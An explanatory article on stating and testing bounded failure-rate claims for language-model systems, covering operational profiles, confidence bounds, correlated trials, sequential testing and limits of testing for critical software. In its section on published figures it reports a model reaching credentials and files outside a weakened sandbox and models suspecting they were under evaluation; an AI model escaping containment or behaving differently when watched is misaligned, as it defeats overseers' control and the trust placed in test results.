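# Bounded failure-rate claims for language-model systems, and why no guarantee covers every use

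## What a bounded failure-rate claim states

A bounded failure-rate claim is a statement that a defined failure of a language-model system occurs no more often than a stated rate, at a stated confidence, within a declared scenario. The declared scenario is a written description of the users, tasks, inputs, tools and conditions to which the claim applies. Engineers have long made such claims about the software that protects industrial plants, and most of their vocabulary also applies to chatbots and other products built on language models. These claims differ from benchmark scores, the usual means of comparing language models. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks, from reliability, which is the chance that a service will do what its users require, without failure, in future use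 under stated conditions.

### The system and its inputs

A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Customers usually use the model as part of a system, in which an operator has combined it with standing instructions, a retrieval step that fetches documents, tools such as a search engine, and filters that block or redirect some requests. Any of these can cause a failure or prevent one. Anthropic, for instance, offers the same model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (Help Net Security,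 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A failure rate for Mythos therefore doesn't apply to Fable, even though both products use the same model.

The same system can also give different answers to the same question. The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and universities, explains in its testing guide that models favour the most probable next token but choose with some randomness, so they sometimes pick a different one. Changes in the retrieved documents or in the conversation so far add more variation. One run is usually enough to show what ordinary software does with an input, but not what a language-model system does, so *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) separates checks that judge a single run from checks that judge many runs together.

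A tester also cannot try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, and a real conversation may contain thousands of tokens. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and a tester cannot safely assume that a system will respond equally well to different wordings of the same request. Zhao cites an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts while preserving their meaning, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points. The effect may not be the same size in current models.

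A failure rate can still be well defined. Write *P(x)* for the share of use that consists of input *x*, and *q(x)* for the chance that the system fails when it receives *x*. The failure rate is then

*p* = Σ *P(x)* · *q(x)*,

where the sum runs over all inputs. Zhao gives the version for deterministic software, in which *q(x)* is always 0 or 1. The distribution *P* is the operational profile: the probabilities of the tasks and conditions that the system meets in use. It depends on the users, so two people with identical software can have different failure rates. And because a random sample drawn from *P* estimates *p* directly, nobody has to list the inputs in order to measure the rate.

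### The parts of the claim

Zhao's example is an imaginary customer-support service that reads a restricted account summary and policy documents, answers billing questions and recommends escalation to staff, but cannot change an account. The operator accepts the service only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on severe failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. These numbers are also illustrative. The full claim has nine parts.

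| Part | In the billing-dispute claim |
|---|---|
| System version | One fixed combination of model, instructions, generation settings, retrieval, filters, permissions and routing |
| Declared scenario | Customers who dispute a bill with a service that can read account summaries but not alter accounts |
| Operational profile | How often each type of dispute, language and customer circumstance comes up |
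| Trial | One conversation, from a new dispute to an answer, an escalation, abandonment or a set limit on its length |
| Failure mode | Severe failure: materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Judge | Written rules or a model that labels conversations, calibrated against cases that experts have audited |
| Rate | Below 2.5% of conversations |
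| Confidence | 95%, one-sided |
| Period of validity | Until a review date, or until a material change in the service, its users or the judging |

If a claim omits the system version, readers can't tell which system the failure rate describes. This happened in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line that also passed some requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers and so published blended scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The scores were all published under the same model name, but they described different systems and used different definitions of failure.

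The same episode shows why a claim needs an operational profile. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of its tasks. Both figures can be right, because an exam with many science questions differs from everyday sessions. A declared scenario alone would not remove the ambiguity, because it specifies which tasks are included but not how often each occurs. Zhao cites a case in which OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. For the same model, a simple weighted average gives a failure rate of about 13% if nine-tenths of the questions resemble the easier set, and about 41% if nine-tenths resemble the harder one.

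A failure-rate claim needs to define what counts as one trial, such as a single reply or a whole conversation. If each reply independently has a 0.25% chance of a severe failure, about 2.5% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either number.

If a claim doesn't specify the failure mode, people can disagree about whether refusals count as failures and how to treat differences in severity. A billing assistant that declines every hard question makes few false statements but also resolves few disputes. An awkward phrase and a leaked account are both defects, but an operator who counts them together learns little about either. The choice of judge also matters, because a judge's verdict can differ from whether a failure actually occurred. If the operator replaces the judge between two tests, the measured rate may change even if the service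 hasn't.

The period of validity is easy to leave out, because a percentage looks permanent. *CITP's After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit that researchers ran before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 and again about a week after them. ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 2 of 576 answers the first time and in 34 of 616 the second. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built in; afterwards none did. The researchers changed some questions to the past tense for the second round, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, anyone who relied on the earlier figure in mid-November would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about sixteen.

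### Rate, confidence and count

In the billing claim, 2.5% is a limit on how often the service fails, and 95% describes the method used to calculate that limit. The limit is an upper confidence bound, which is a value calculated from a sample by a method whose results fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated samples, here 5%. The 95% does not mean that 95% of conversations go well. An operator who asks for 99% confidence instead gets a higher bound from the same data, but the service's actual failure rate stays the same.

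In Zhao's worked case, the test gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The operator does not accept the service because the bound is over the limit, even though the estimate is under it. Twelve severe failures in 667 independent conversations would produce roughly these figures, while 27 in 1,500 would leave the estimate at 1.8% and lower the bound to just under 2.5%. The smaller test provides too little evidence to support the claim, but as Zhao points out, rejection does not prove that the true rate exceeds the limit.

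A failure rate is also different from a count of failures. A service that fails in 1% of conversations and handles 10 million a day has 100,000 failures a day, while a small firm with the same rate and 200 conversations a day has two. The risk in any one conversation is the same for both. A regulator weighing total harm, or a manager deciding how many people should answer complaints, needs the count.

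One way to set the limit is to divide the loss the operator can tolerate per trial, *L*, by the average cost of a failure, *C*. The expected loss per trial is *p* · *C*, which stays within *L* as long as *p* is no greater than *L/C*. An operator who can tolerate a loss of 50 cents per conversation, and who pays $20 in refunds and staff time for each severe failure, would set the limit at 0.50/20, or 2.5%. If the average failure costs $2,000, the limit drops to 0.025%, and the operator needs a far larger test to support it. If several failure modes have different costs, the operator can multiply each mode's rate by its cost and compare the sum with *L*.

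This arithmetic works well for losses that an operator can price and average, but poorly for rare, very large ones, because a small firm may not survive long enough for the average to matter. It also doesn't specify whose loss counts. A customer who pays a wrong bill on the assistant's advice might choose a much smaller *L* than the company would.

### Looking for faults and estimating rates

Even an excellent test may not give a failure rate. Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, testers deliberately choose hard or suspicious cases to find and remove faults. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether the evidence supports a claim about the remaining risk. Debug testing is like a driving lesson in which the instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong. The share of botched attempts in those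 lessons doesn't measure the pupil's error rate on the road.

The number of faults in software is a poor guide to how often it fails. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 100/5,000, or 0.02, failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. Challenge benchmarks for language models resemble debug testing because they use difficult tasks chosen to expose weaknesses. A tester can sometimes recover a failure rate from such cases by reweighting them to their natural frequency, but only if the test includes every region of use that the claim covers, because reweighting cannot account for conversations that nobody sampled.

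Reliability is narrower than safety or security. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. A service that often makes harmless mistakes is unreliable but not dangerous. A service with a very low failure rate may still be insecure, because an attacker does not draw inputs from the operational profile. An attacker who finds one phrase that makes the billing assistant disclose account details will send that phrase every time, however rare it is among honest customers. Zhao therefore wants any security claim to be supported by adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning as well as the average failure rate.

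A post on the blog Gojiberries proposes claims that combine bounds within declared scenarios with properties, run-time controls and monitoring. For the billing service, a property would be that the assistant cannot change an account. This holds whatever text the model produces, provided that the operator has set the permissions correctly. A run-time control might be a filter that stops a reply containing another customer's details, or a rule that sends large disputes to staff. The operator would use monitoring to detect when customers, documents or failures no longer resemble those in the test. The combination is sensible because a permission can exclude an action that no feasible sample would show to be rare enough. It does not relax the bound itself, though. If the service includes a filter, the filter is part of the system version, and the operator has to test the service with it switched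 on.

### Two published figures

Anthropic's sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5.2 supplies several parts of a bounded claim, including a clear model version, trial and failure mode. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to contain a program. Anthropic ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files placed outside it in 3.1% of them. If the scenarios count as independent draws from one population, these results give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3.9% on the failure rate.

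The 3.1% figure comes from a search for faults and lacks an operational profile, since most of the scenarios had no solution except escape, and few users set such tasks. It is useful for comparison with Mythos 5.1 (21%) and Mythos 5 (39%), but the sample is too small to distinguish it from Claude Opus 5.5 (3.3%). Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

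A rate from monitoring has a different weakness, because monitoring can miss failures. Anthropic reported in its September 1, 2026 system card, a document on a model's tests and risks, that certain unwanted actions taken to complete a user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Readers would need to know how many such actions the monitoring misses to treat that figure as a bound on all of them.

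The second figure comes from a test of chatbots' answers to voters, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the 2026 midterms. Gardner (2026) summarises the method in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven platforms. The test covered 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

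The trial here is one answer, and the two failure modes differ in severity. The system is harder to specify, because 13.9% is an average over seven products and a voter typically asks one. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Autocomplete suggestions are real searches, so they are better test questions than ones a researcher invents, though people may write differently to a chatbot and ask follow-up questions. Gardner gives no size for the October sample, so a reader cannot calculate a bound from the summary. The platforms gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of Spanish voting questions and 14% of the same questions in English, and a failure mode limited to false statements would not count these.

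Other tests of election answers produced very different results. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models. States United's *AI and Elections* gives error rates of 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in one round of questions, and 0% for both in a later round. These results do not contradict one another, because the testers used different questions, dates, products and definitions of error. For the same reason, none of them is a general error rate for chatbots on elections.

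The sharpest dispute over the nonprofit's test was about which version of the system it measured. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that the researchers had run part of the test through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model, and that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. If so, the one-in-three figure describes a configuration that few voters used. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them comparable. That is the right kind of evidence, but the comparison was internal and NPR gives no numbers from it. Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, which doesn't show that they would have corrected the answers.

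When election officials and researchers tested five models in early 2024, they also went through APIs, and *AP's Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections threaten to keep voters from* (2024) noted that this was not exactly how people use chatbots. The Princeton audit avoided this problem, but at a smaller scale. For the round after the election, CITP's researchers recruited 167 ChatGPT users and had them install a browser extension. The extension sent the questions through the users' own accounts, with their stored memories on for half the answers and off for the rest.

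## Calculating an upper bound from a sample

After writing down a claim and judging a sample of trials, an operator still has to work out how high the true failure rate could be. The simplest calculation assumes that the trials are independent draws from the operational profile, that the system does not change during the test, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Under these assumptions, each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability *p*.

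### When nothing fails

One trial succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The upper bound *U* is the rate at which a clean test would have only a small chance α, usually 5%:

(1 − *U*)^*n* = α, so *U* = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the 95% bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To show a rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. A rate below 0.1% requires 2,995, and each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many trials.

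A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such prompts is 0.57%, or about one in 174. But Kaur calculates that a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a real system in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*. Their program translates plain descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering models. A language model writes a draft, an industrial checker lists the errors, and the language model revises the draft until the checker finds none. First drafts passed in 309 of 604 cases, and all 604 passed after at most seven rounds of repair. This gives an upper bound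 of 0.495% on the rate at which the loop fails to produce an accepted draft. LaVoie and colleagues restrict the claim to similar prompts and the same set-up, and they did not test whether the accepted drafts described the right system.

### When some trials fail

The same reasoning works when the test contains failures. If *k* of *n* trials fail, the upper bound is the rate at which a result as good as this, with *k* failures or fewer, would have a chance of only α:

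Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *U*^*i* · (1 − *U*)^(*n* − *i*) = α, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* trials fail. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. Statistical software calculates it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound is valid. If the true rate lies above the calculated bound, the test must have produced one of the unusually low failure counts, which together have a probability of at most α.

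A tester who wants to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence can therefore choose among several plans:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

All three plans give a system that fails 1% of the time less than a 5% chance of passing, but they differ in how often they reject better systems. The cheapest plan has almost a 50% chance of rejecting a system with a 0.2% failure rate, so an operator who expects a few failures may save money by paying for a longer test.

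A failed test can leave it unclear whether the system kept the limit, so *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) classifies results with a two-sided 95% interval. The system kept the limit if the whole interval is at or below it, and broke the limit if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. The billing service had twelve severe failures in 667 conversations, which gives an interval from about 0.9% to 3.1%. This interval includes the limit of 2.5%, so the result is undetermined. The operator should plan any larger test as a new test.

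### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct upper bound over repeated samples, not the probability that this service is within the limit. The two can differ widely.

Suppose an operator tests 100 services, of which 90 fail in 1.1% of conversations and ten in 0.1%. About three of the 90 and seven of the ten will get through 299 conversations without a failure. The method's guarantee holds, since fewer than 5% of the 90 passed. Yet about three in ten of the services with a bound below 1% have a true rate above 1%, because most of the services tested had a rate above 1%.

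A Bayesian credible bound does give a probability that the failure rate of the particular service being tested is below the bound, but it needs a prior, a distribution expressing what the assessor believed about the rate before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the 95% credible bound after *n* clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)). This is almost identical to the Clopper–Pearson bound and falls below 1% after 298 clean trials. The Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives a bound of 0.64% after 299 clean trials, compared with just under 1% for the uniform prior. Even assessors who expect the same average rate can disagree. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which three assessors all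 expect one failure in 10,000 uses, but their confidence before any testing that the software fails no more often than that ranges from 60% to 83%.

Kaur avoids choosing a full prior by calculating how far a clean test should shift the odds between two specific rates. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that the model fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it fails 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter. An assessor with strong reasons for a prior can learn more from a Bayesian bound, but the confidence bound is easier to defend when a supplier publishes a claim to customers who don't share its beliefs.

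### Why the usual error bars fail near zero

Most published error bars for language models use a normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard statistical formulas to model evaluations, and the usual one-sided 95% bound of this kind is

*p̂* + 1.645 · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the share of trials that failed. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. But when failures are rare, the number of failures is small even in a large sample, and its distribution is lopsided. With no failures at all, *p̂* is 0, the square root is 0, and the formula gives an upper bound of exactly zero, whether the tester ran ten trials or 10,000.

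The normal approximation is also unreliable when the sample contains one failure. If a system fails 1% of the time, there is a 20% chance of seeing at most one failure in 300 trials. The normal bound is then below the true rate of 1%, so it is wrong four times as often as the 5% expected of a 95% bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound falls below 1% only when there are no failures, which happens 4.9% of the time.

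Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is largest when the true score is near 0% or 100%, but it looks mild here because the simulation drew true scores evenly from the whole range.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the approximate Wilson interval over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider wider than necessary. This is good advice for estimating a score, but it suits a promised limit less well, because the extra width keeps the chance of error from exceeding 5% at any true failure rate. For example, a one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 clean trials, but a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of producing 268 clean trials.

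### Replies from the same user

The exact formula still gives a false bound if the trials are not independent. Suppose an operator samples 2,000 replies, ten from each of 200 users. Some users ask harder questions, or write in a language the system handles badly, so their failures cluster. Statisticians measure this by the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if one failed reply tells nothing about the same user's other replies, and 1 if a user's replies all fail or all succeed. With *m* replies per user, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by the design effect,

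1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.2 this is 2.8, so the 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 2,000/2.8, or 714, independent ones.

If none of the replies fails, the naive bound is 0.15%, and using 714 in the zero-failure formula raises it to 0.42%. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the Clopper–Pearson method needs a whole number of independent trials. She recommends modeling the clustering instead, for example with a beta-binomial, in which each user has their own failure rate. With ρ = 0.2, that model gives a bound of about 0.28%, so the naive bound is far too low by either method. The two methods give different bounds because the design effect describes how much an estimated rate varies, not the probability of seeing no failures.

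Both corrections need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test without failures, because results that never vary contain no information about whether failures cluster. Salako and Zhao analyse a model in which each failure is followed by another with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 299 consecutive trials without a failure, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. In the extreme case, where every trial repeats the first outcome, a system with the same failure rate has a 99% chance of passing a test of any length.

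In their Bayesian analysis, if an assessor gives even a 5% chance to positive correlation, the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs first rises as trials without failures accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. A very long failure-free run starts to suggest that the tests were too easy, or that the judge misses failures, more than that the system is reliable.

An operator who doesn't know ρ can count users instead of replies. If 200 independently chosen users had no failures, then at 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of users would see a failure in their ten replies. The share of replies that fail cannot exceed the share of users with at least one failed reply, so 1.5% is also an upper bound for replies, however correlated each user's replies are. This is ten times the naive bound of 0.15%, which would have been valid if the operator had sampled one reply from each of 2,000 users.

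The same question arises for the 604 clean cases of LaVoie and colleagues, which come from 151 prompts given to four language models. A prompt that is hard for one model may be hard for the others. Counting only prompts gives a bound of 2.0%, four times the published figure. A customer who uses only one of the four models also has 151 relevant trials. Clustering doesn't always matter much, though. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors for votes from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, because few votes shared a prompt.

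### Running one prompt many times

Repeated runs of a single prompt are an extreme form of clustering. They measure *q(x)*, the chance of failure on one input, while the claim is about the average of *q(x)* over the operational profile. Three hundred runs of one billing question without a failure show that this question rarely causes one, but provide no information about other billing questions.

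The effective number of trials from *N* runs of one prompt is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same item on a coding benchmark. Even at 0.59, repeating an item any number of times gives no more information than 1.7 independent items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when models rated the same answer ten times, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore usually add prompts rather than repeat them. If each prompt either always fails or always succeeds, 300 runs without a failure support an upper bound of 1.0% when they come from 300 prompts, but 9.5% when they come from 30 prompts run ten times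 each.

Running each prompt several times is useful for measuring performance on a fixed list of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. More runs per question make both estimates more precise, but intervals for generalized accuracy remain wider because they also allow for the choice of questions. A bounded failure-rate claim about future use needs to be based on generalized accuracy.

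NIST fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models. These statistical models separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. Two tasks had the same average score, about 83%, but differed in where the variation came from. On word problems about tables, the language models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question, so new questions would be more useful there. On a test of logical fallacies, more of the variation came from repeated runs of the same question.

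Published counts can also be of prompts rather than responses. Kaur examines the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports that four of 328 test prompts drew a harmful response, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response from the card, even though responses are what users receive. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how the trials depended on one another.

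### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the tester plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473. After a second failure, the tester extends it to 628. Each sample size is correct for a plan fixed in advance, but the tester has had three chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time passes at one of the three stages with probability 9.3%. With no limit on the number of extensions, it would be certain to pass eventually. Starting a fresh test after each rejection and publishing only the one that passed has the same defect. If each test has a 5% risk of passing such a system, the risk that at least one of three tests passes it is 14%.

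The chance of error grows with the number of times the results are checked. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times as the results came in. Methods designed for a fixed sample, with a nominal error rate of 5%, were wrong in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the same methods were wrong in less than 4% of runs.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before the test, and to publish the result whatever it is. A tester who wants the option to stop early needs a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the bounds are valid at all times if and only if they are valid whenever the tester chooses to stop, as long as that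 choice depends only on results already seen.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% among all possible looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives look number *n* a share proportional to 1/*n*², so the shares add up to 5% even if the looks never end. The resulting bound is easy to prove but needs far more trials than necessary when failures are rare, because it relies on an inequality that doesn't account for how little the results vary when *p* is near zero. It would take about 139,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%.

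A running score does far better. The tester starts with a score of 1 and chooses a hoped-for rate in advance, say 0.1%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. Each factor is the probability of the result at the hoped-for rate divided by its probability at the 1% limit. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and stop as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 332 trials with no failures, 587 with one and 842 with two, compared with 299, 473 and 628 for the fixed plans. Being able to stop early thus requires about a tenth more trials when nothing fails, and about a third more with two failures.

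### Testing many scenarios at once

An operator may want separate bounds for 20 scenarios, such as different languages or types of dispute. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the operator won't know which ones are.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of bounds. With 20 scenarios, each bound is allowed an error of 0.25%, and the number of clean trials needed to show a rate below 1% rises from 299 to 597 per scenario, or 11,940 in all. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the correction holds even if the tests are related. Assuming independence would save only three trials per scenario.

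Whether an operator needs the correction depends on the claim. An operator who launches the service only in the scenarios that pass, or publishes the 20 bounds as a set, should apply it, because a bad scenario will sometimes pass by luck. An operator who claims only that all 20 rates are below 1%, and only if every test passes at 95% confidence, doesn't need it. If that claim is false, at least one scenario is over the limit and has less than a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all 20 pass is also below 5%.

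### One bound for a mix of traffic

An operator who knows the mix of traffic can also combine the bounds for separate scenarios into a bound for the whole service. If scenario *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of use and has failure rate *p*ᵢ, the overall rate is Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. Once the operator has corrected the upper bounds *U*ᵢ so that they all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the overall rate is at most Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ with the same confidence.

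In a hypothetical example, 60% of billing disputes are in English and concern a single charge, 30% are in English and concern a subscription, and 10% are in other languages. The operator tests 600, 300 and 100 conversations respectively, and none fails. If each scenario is allowed one third of a 5% error probability, the upper bounds on the failure rates are 0.68%, 1.36% and 4.01%. Their sum, weighted by each scenario's share of disputes, is 1.2%.

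That bound is valid but loose, because it allows for the worst case in all three scenarios at once. If no trial fails, the operator can calculate a tighter one. The chance of seeing no failures is close to *e* to the power −Σ *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *n*ᵢ is the number of trials in scenario *i*. This chance is at least 5% only if Σ *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ is no more than about 3. The overall failure rate is then at most 3 times the largest value of *w*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ. In the example, all three ratios equal 0.001, so the bound is 0.3%, the same as for 1,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole mix.

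Under this formula, the bound is weaker when the test doesn't match the traffic. A second company has the same service, but its disputes are 20% single charges, 30% subscriptions and 50% other languages. Its largest ratio is 0.5/100, so the same 1,000 clean conversations support a bound of only 1.5%. If the mix is unknown or keeps changing, the operator can claim no better than the bound for the least-tested scenario, about 3%.

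## How low a rate testing can show: critical software and vehicles

Running enough failure-free trials to show a low failure rate is mostly a question of budget for a billing assistant, but aircraft controls would need too many to show that they meet the usual target. Engineers most often give that target as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the target formally excludes software faults, and argue that software shouldn't be exempt where engineers treat every other risk numerically.

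### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours replace trials. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound after *t* hours without a failure is about 3/*t*. Showing a rate below one per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A thousand units running in parallel would take about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA with a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

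The target of one failure per billion hours is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Their figures imply roughly 100 million flight hours. Even if the whole fleet retired without such a failure, its record would support a bound of only 3 failures per 100 million hours, thirty times the target.

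Redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed, because measuring how often redundant versions of a program fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. Suppose three teams write separate versions, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system acts on the majority answer. At one execution per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently. Without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so even teams that work separately tend to fail on the same ones.

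### Counting and fixing faults

Adams's IBM study shows that the number of faults developers remove is poor evidence of a low failure rate. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, sort the study's faults into eight classes by how often a user would meet them, from once in about 5,000 years to once in about 19 months. The two classes met least often contain 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user sees. The two met most often contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures.

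Fixes can also do damage. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures to an earlier attempt to fix something else.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as faults are repaired. Littlewood and Strigini think they work well for modest targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Butler and Finelli extrapolated another program's trend to their target failure rate and calculated that reaching it would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take hundreds of thousands of years to find.

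### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on without failing. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance that *m* more trials succeed after *n* successes in a row is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half. A billing service that has handled 299 conversations without a severe failure has about an even chance of handling another 299 without one, and a 9% chance of handling another 2,990 without one.

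An assessor with a more favourable prior can expect a longer run without failure, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the system has run for 1,000. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the assessor must have believed before the test began that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

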